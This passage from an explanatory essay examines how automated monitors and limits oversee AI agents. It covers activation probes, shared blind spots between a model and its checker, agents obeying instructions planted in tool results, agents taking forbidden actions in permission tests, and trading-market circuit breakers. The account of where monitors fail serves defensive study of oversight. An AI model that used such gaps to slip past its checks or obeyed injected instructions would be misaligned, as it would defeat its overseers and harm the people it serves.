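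In November 2026 the company Reflection AI reported even better results for a probe on its own model. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while a language model that read the text detected 72.7% (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*). The probe slowed the system by only 0.6%, but it needed an extra graphics processor. Language models had labelled the passages as harmful or safe, so the scores measure agreement with those labels, including any mistakes in them.

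A probe with a high accuracy score can still be useless as an alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, trained a probe to predict when a small agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's results. It scored 0.92 at ranking dangerous attempts above safe ones, where 0.5 is chance. But when Gao set the alarm threshold to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, the probe caught none of the 38 cases that contained a dangerous attempt. Each case consisted of ten attempts. With a 5% chance of a false alarm on each of ten independent checks, there would be at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Keeping false alarms to 5% of cases therefore requires a much stricter threshold for each attempt, and no dangerous attempt scored high enough to set off the alarm. Gao considers 38 cases too few for a firm conclusion.

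The benefits office could check its model's recommendations and any written reasoning the supplier provided. Only someone with access to the model's internals could run a probe.

### Shared blind spots

A second model is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the benefits model is wrong on 5% of claims and a second model misses a tenth of those errors, only 0.5% of claims go wrong undetected. But both models probably learned from much of the same web text. If that text mostly says that people who resign can't claim benefits, the second model may miss nearly all the errors that come from this rule, even if it catches most others.

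Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this especially among accurate models and models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) suggests that an office would only partly solve this by buying its checking model from a different company. In tests of 15 models, pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but didn't shrink their shared blind spot. Reading the models' activations instead of their answers reduced the false claims that both models in a pair accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because this method was more accurate, as the errors were at least as correlated as before.

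### Judging an action without the data behind it

Even a perfect monitor can't reliably judge an action when the right answer depends on information it never received. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) shows this with 123 pairs of identical actions. In each pair, one action followed an instruction from the user, and the other followed an instruction in text returned by a tool, which an attacker could have planted. A check that receives only the action can do no better than chance. When also given the context, a 7-billion-parameter model told the two apart about 97% of the time, but a 3-billion-parameter model did so only 56% of the time.

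The effect of a command can also depend on files that the check hasn't read. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command for clearing out old build files. What it deletes is set by a file in the project, so the same command could remove temporary files in one project and all the source code in another. Their system, Caper, tries each command out first:

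1. Save a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, which has no network access.
2. Run the command and record which files it changed, which passwords or keys it read, and which connections it attempted.
3. Have a language model compare these effects with the user's request.
4. Keep the result if the model approves. Otherwise restore the snapshot and tell the agent why.

On tasks where a harmless-looking command ran a destructive tool, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of the six existing systems tested, including auto mode. Caper blocked only 1% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool. Trying an action and then restoring a snapshot works for effects that stay inside the computer, but not for an email to a claimant, because restoring the snapshot doesn't unsend the email.

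A refusal can't be tried out either. An automated check on the March recommendation would have received a refusal, a plausible reason and a citation that supported the rule on resignations. None of these would have shown that the search had missed the page on carers. The check could have caught the error only if it had run its own search of the guidance or had already been given the exemption.

### Writing down what is allowed

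In Yang and colleagues' test, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results, so nobody had told the agent or the check about them. For example, one request was to delete old files from certain experiments, but an unstated rule allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files. Neither using a stronger model nor supplying more information about the files reliably helped.

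The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating what the agent could change, and reran the checks on the same actions. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, Qwen Code's from 80% to 20%, and Codex's from 92% to 20–26%. The checks also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, none of the 384 runs produced a forbidden action.

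These sentences came from the test's answer key, so they were complete and correct. A busy user would leave things out. A clear rule also doesn't guarantee that the check will enforce it. In one run, Codex's check rated 16 actions as poorly authorised but approved them, usually because the damage would be small or reversible. Still, people can decide what an agent may do in advance and without time pressure. In the benefits office, a manager could write that the system must look up every exemption before it recommends refusing a claim because of a resignation.

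### Limits that need no judgement at the time

The software developer Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Restricting access works even if no one recognises a particular action as dangerous.

Restricted permissions are the most common example. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent could edit certain files but couldn't use the network. The check never examined those actions. OpenAI warns that broad exceptions, such as allowing every command that starts with "python", can remove the boundary altogether. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that engineers at the robotics company Nuro ban the most dangerous commands, and that an engineer manually reviews work that affects other teams.

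A spending cap limits the size of a loss. If an agent can pay out at most £2,000 a day and someone notices a fault after three days, the most it can lose is £6,000. This protects the office's budget but not claimants, because a wrongful refusal costs the office nothing. A cap on refusals would protect claimants better. For instance, the software could stop issuing refusals automatically once they exceeded 40% of a day's decisions. But no such limit would have stopped the single refusal on 10 March.

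Delays and reversible actions leave time to correct a mistake. The office could pay approved claims immediately but hold refusal letters for two days. This helps only if someone examines the claim in that time, and it makes claimants wait longer for an answer. The office could also make provisional payments while a refusal is under appeal. It might not recover all the money, but that loss is easier to put right than an eviction.

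Releasing a new version in stages limits how many people it can affect if it is faulty. If the office receives 100,000 claims a year and gives a new model 10% of them, the model handles about 190 a week. At that rate, collecting the 820 checked claims needed to detect a rise in errors from 5% to 7% would take more than four weeks, and the supplier's next monthly version would be due by then. A small first stage can reveal a gross failure, such as a model that refuses everyone, but it could easily miss a modest decline in accuracy.

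### What happened in financial trading

Stock markets have relied on limits like these for years, because computers trade much faster than people can supervise. The best-known failure was at Knight Capital, an American trading firm. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described it in a 2013 order against the firm.

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital began using new trading software that was meant to run on eight servers, but a technician had failed to install it on one. That server still held a disused function, which the new software's instructions activated by accident. The function no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept buying and selling. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

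Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Once trading had gone wrong, staff tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked properly, which made the problem worse. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but it hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders, and the account built up positions worth billions.

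The SEC's market access rule, in force since 2011, already required brokers to have automatic controls that block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit or look like errors. Knight paid $12 million in the first case brought under the rule. EU rules likewise require firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price and size of orders, and to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. The losses such controls prevent are hard to measure because blocked orders are rarely reported. Knight's case shows that a limit must be able to stop an action, and that people may fail to diagnose a fault while it is still causing damage.

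Trading halts suspend a single share or a whole market when prices move too far. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends it for the day. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, prices in one important futures market began to recover just after a five-second pause. The timing is encouraging, but nobody can know what would have happened without the pause, and many individual shares kept falling afterwards. The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that it had calmed the market without causing harm, though the exchanges were assessing their own mechanism.

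China had a much worse experience in January 2016. Its new rules paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the first trading day and again three days later, when it was open for less than half an hour in total. Regulators then suspended the rules. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing) uses a mathematical model to show how the prospect of a halt can make it more likely, because traders who expect a halt hurry to sell before it happens.

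A benefits office that paused its own system would have less reason to fear such a rush, since claimants gain nothing by applying just before a pause. Its situation is closer to Knight's, where one organisation needed to stop one faulty system. The software could suspend refusals automatically, but people would still have to find the fault, decide when to restart, and process the backlog of claims.
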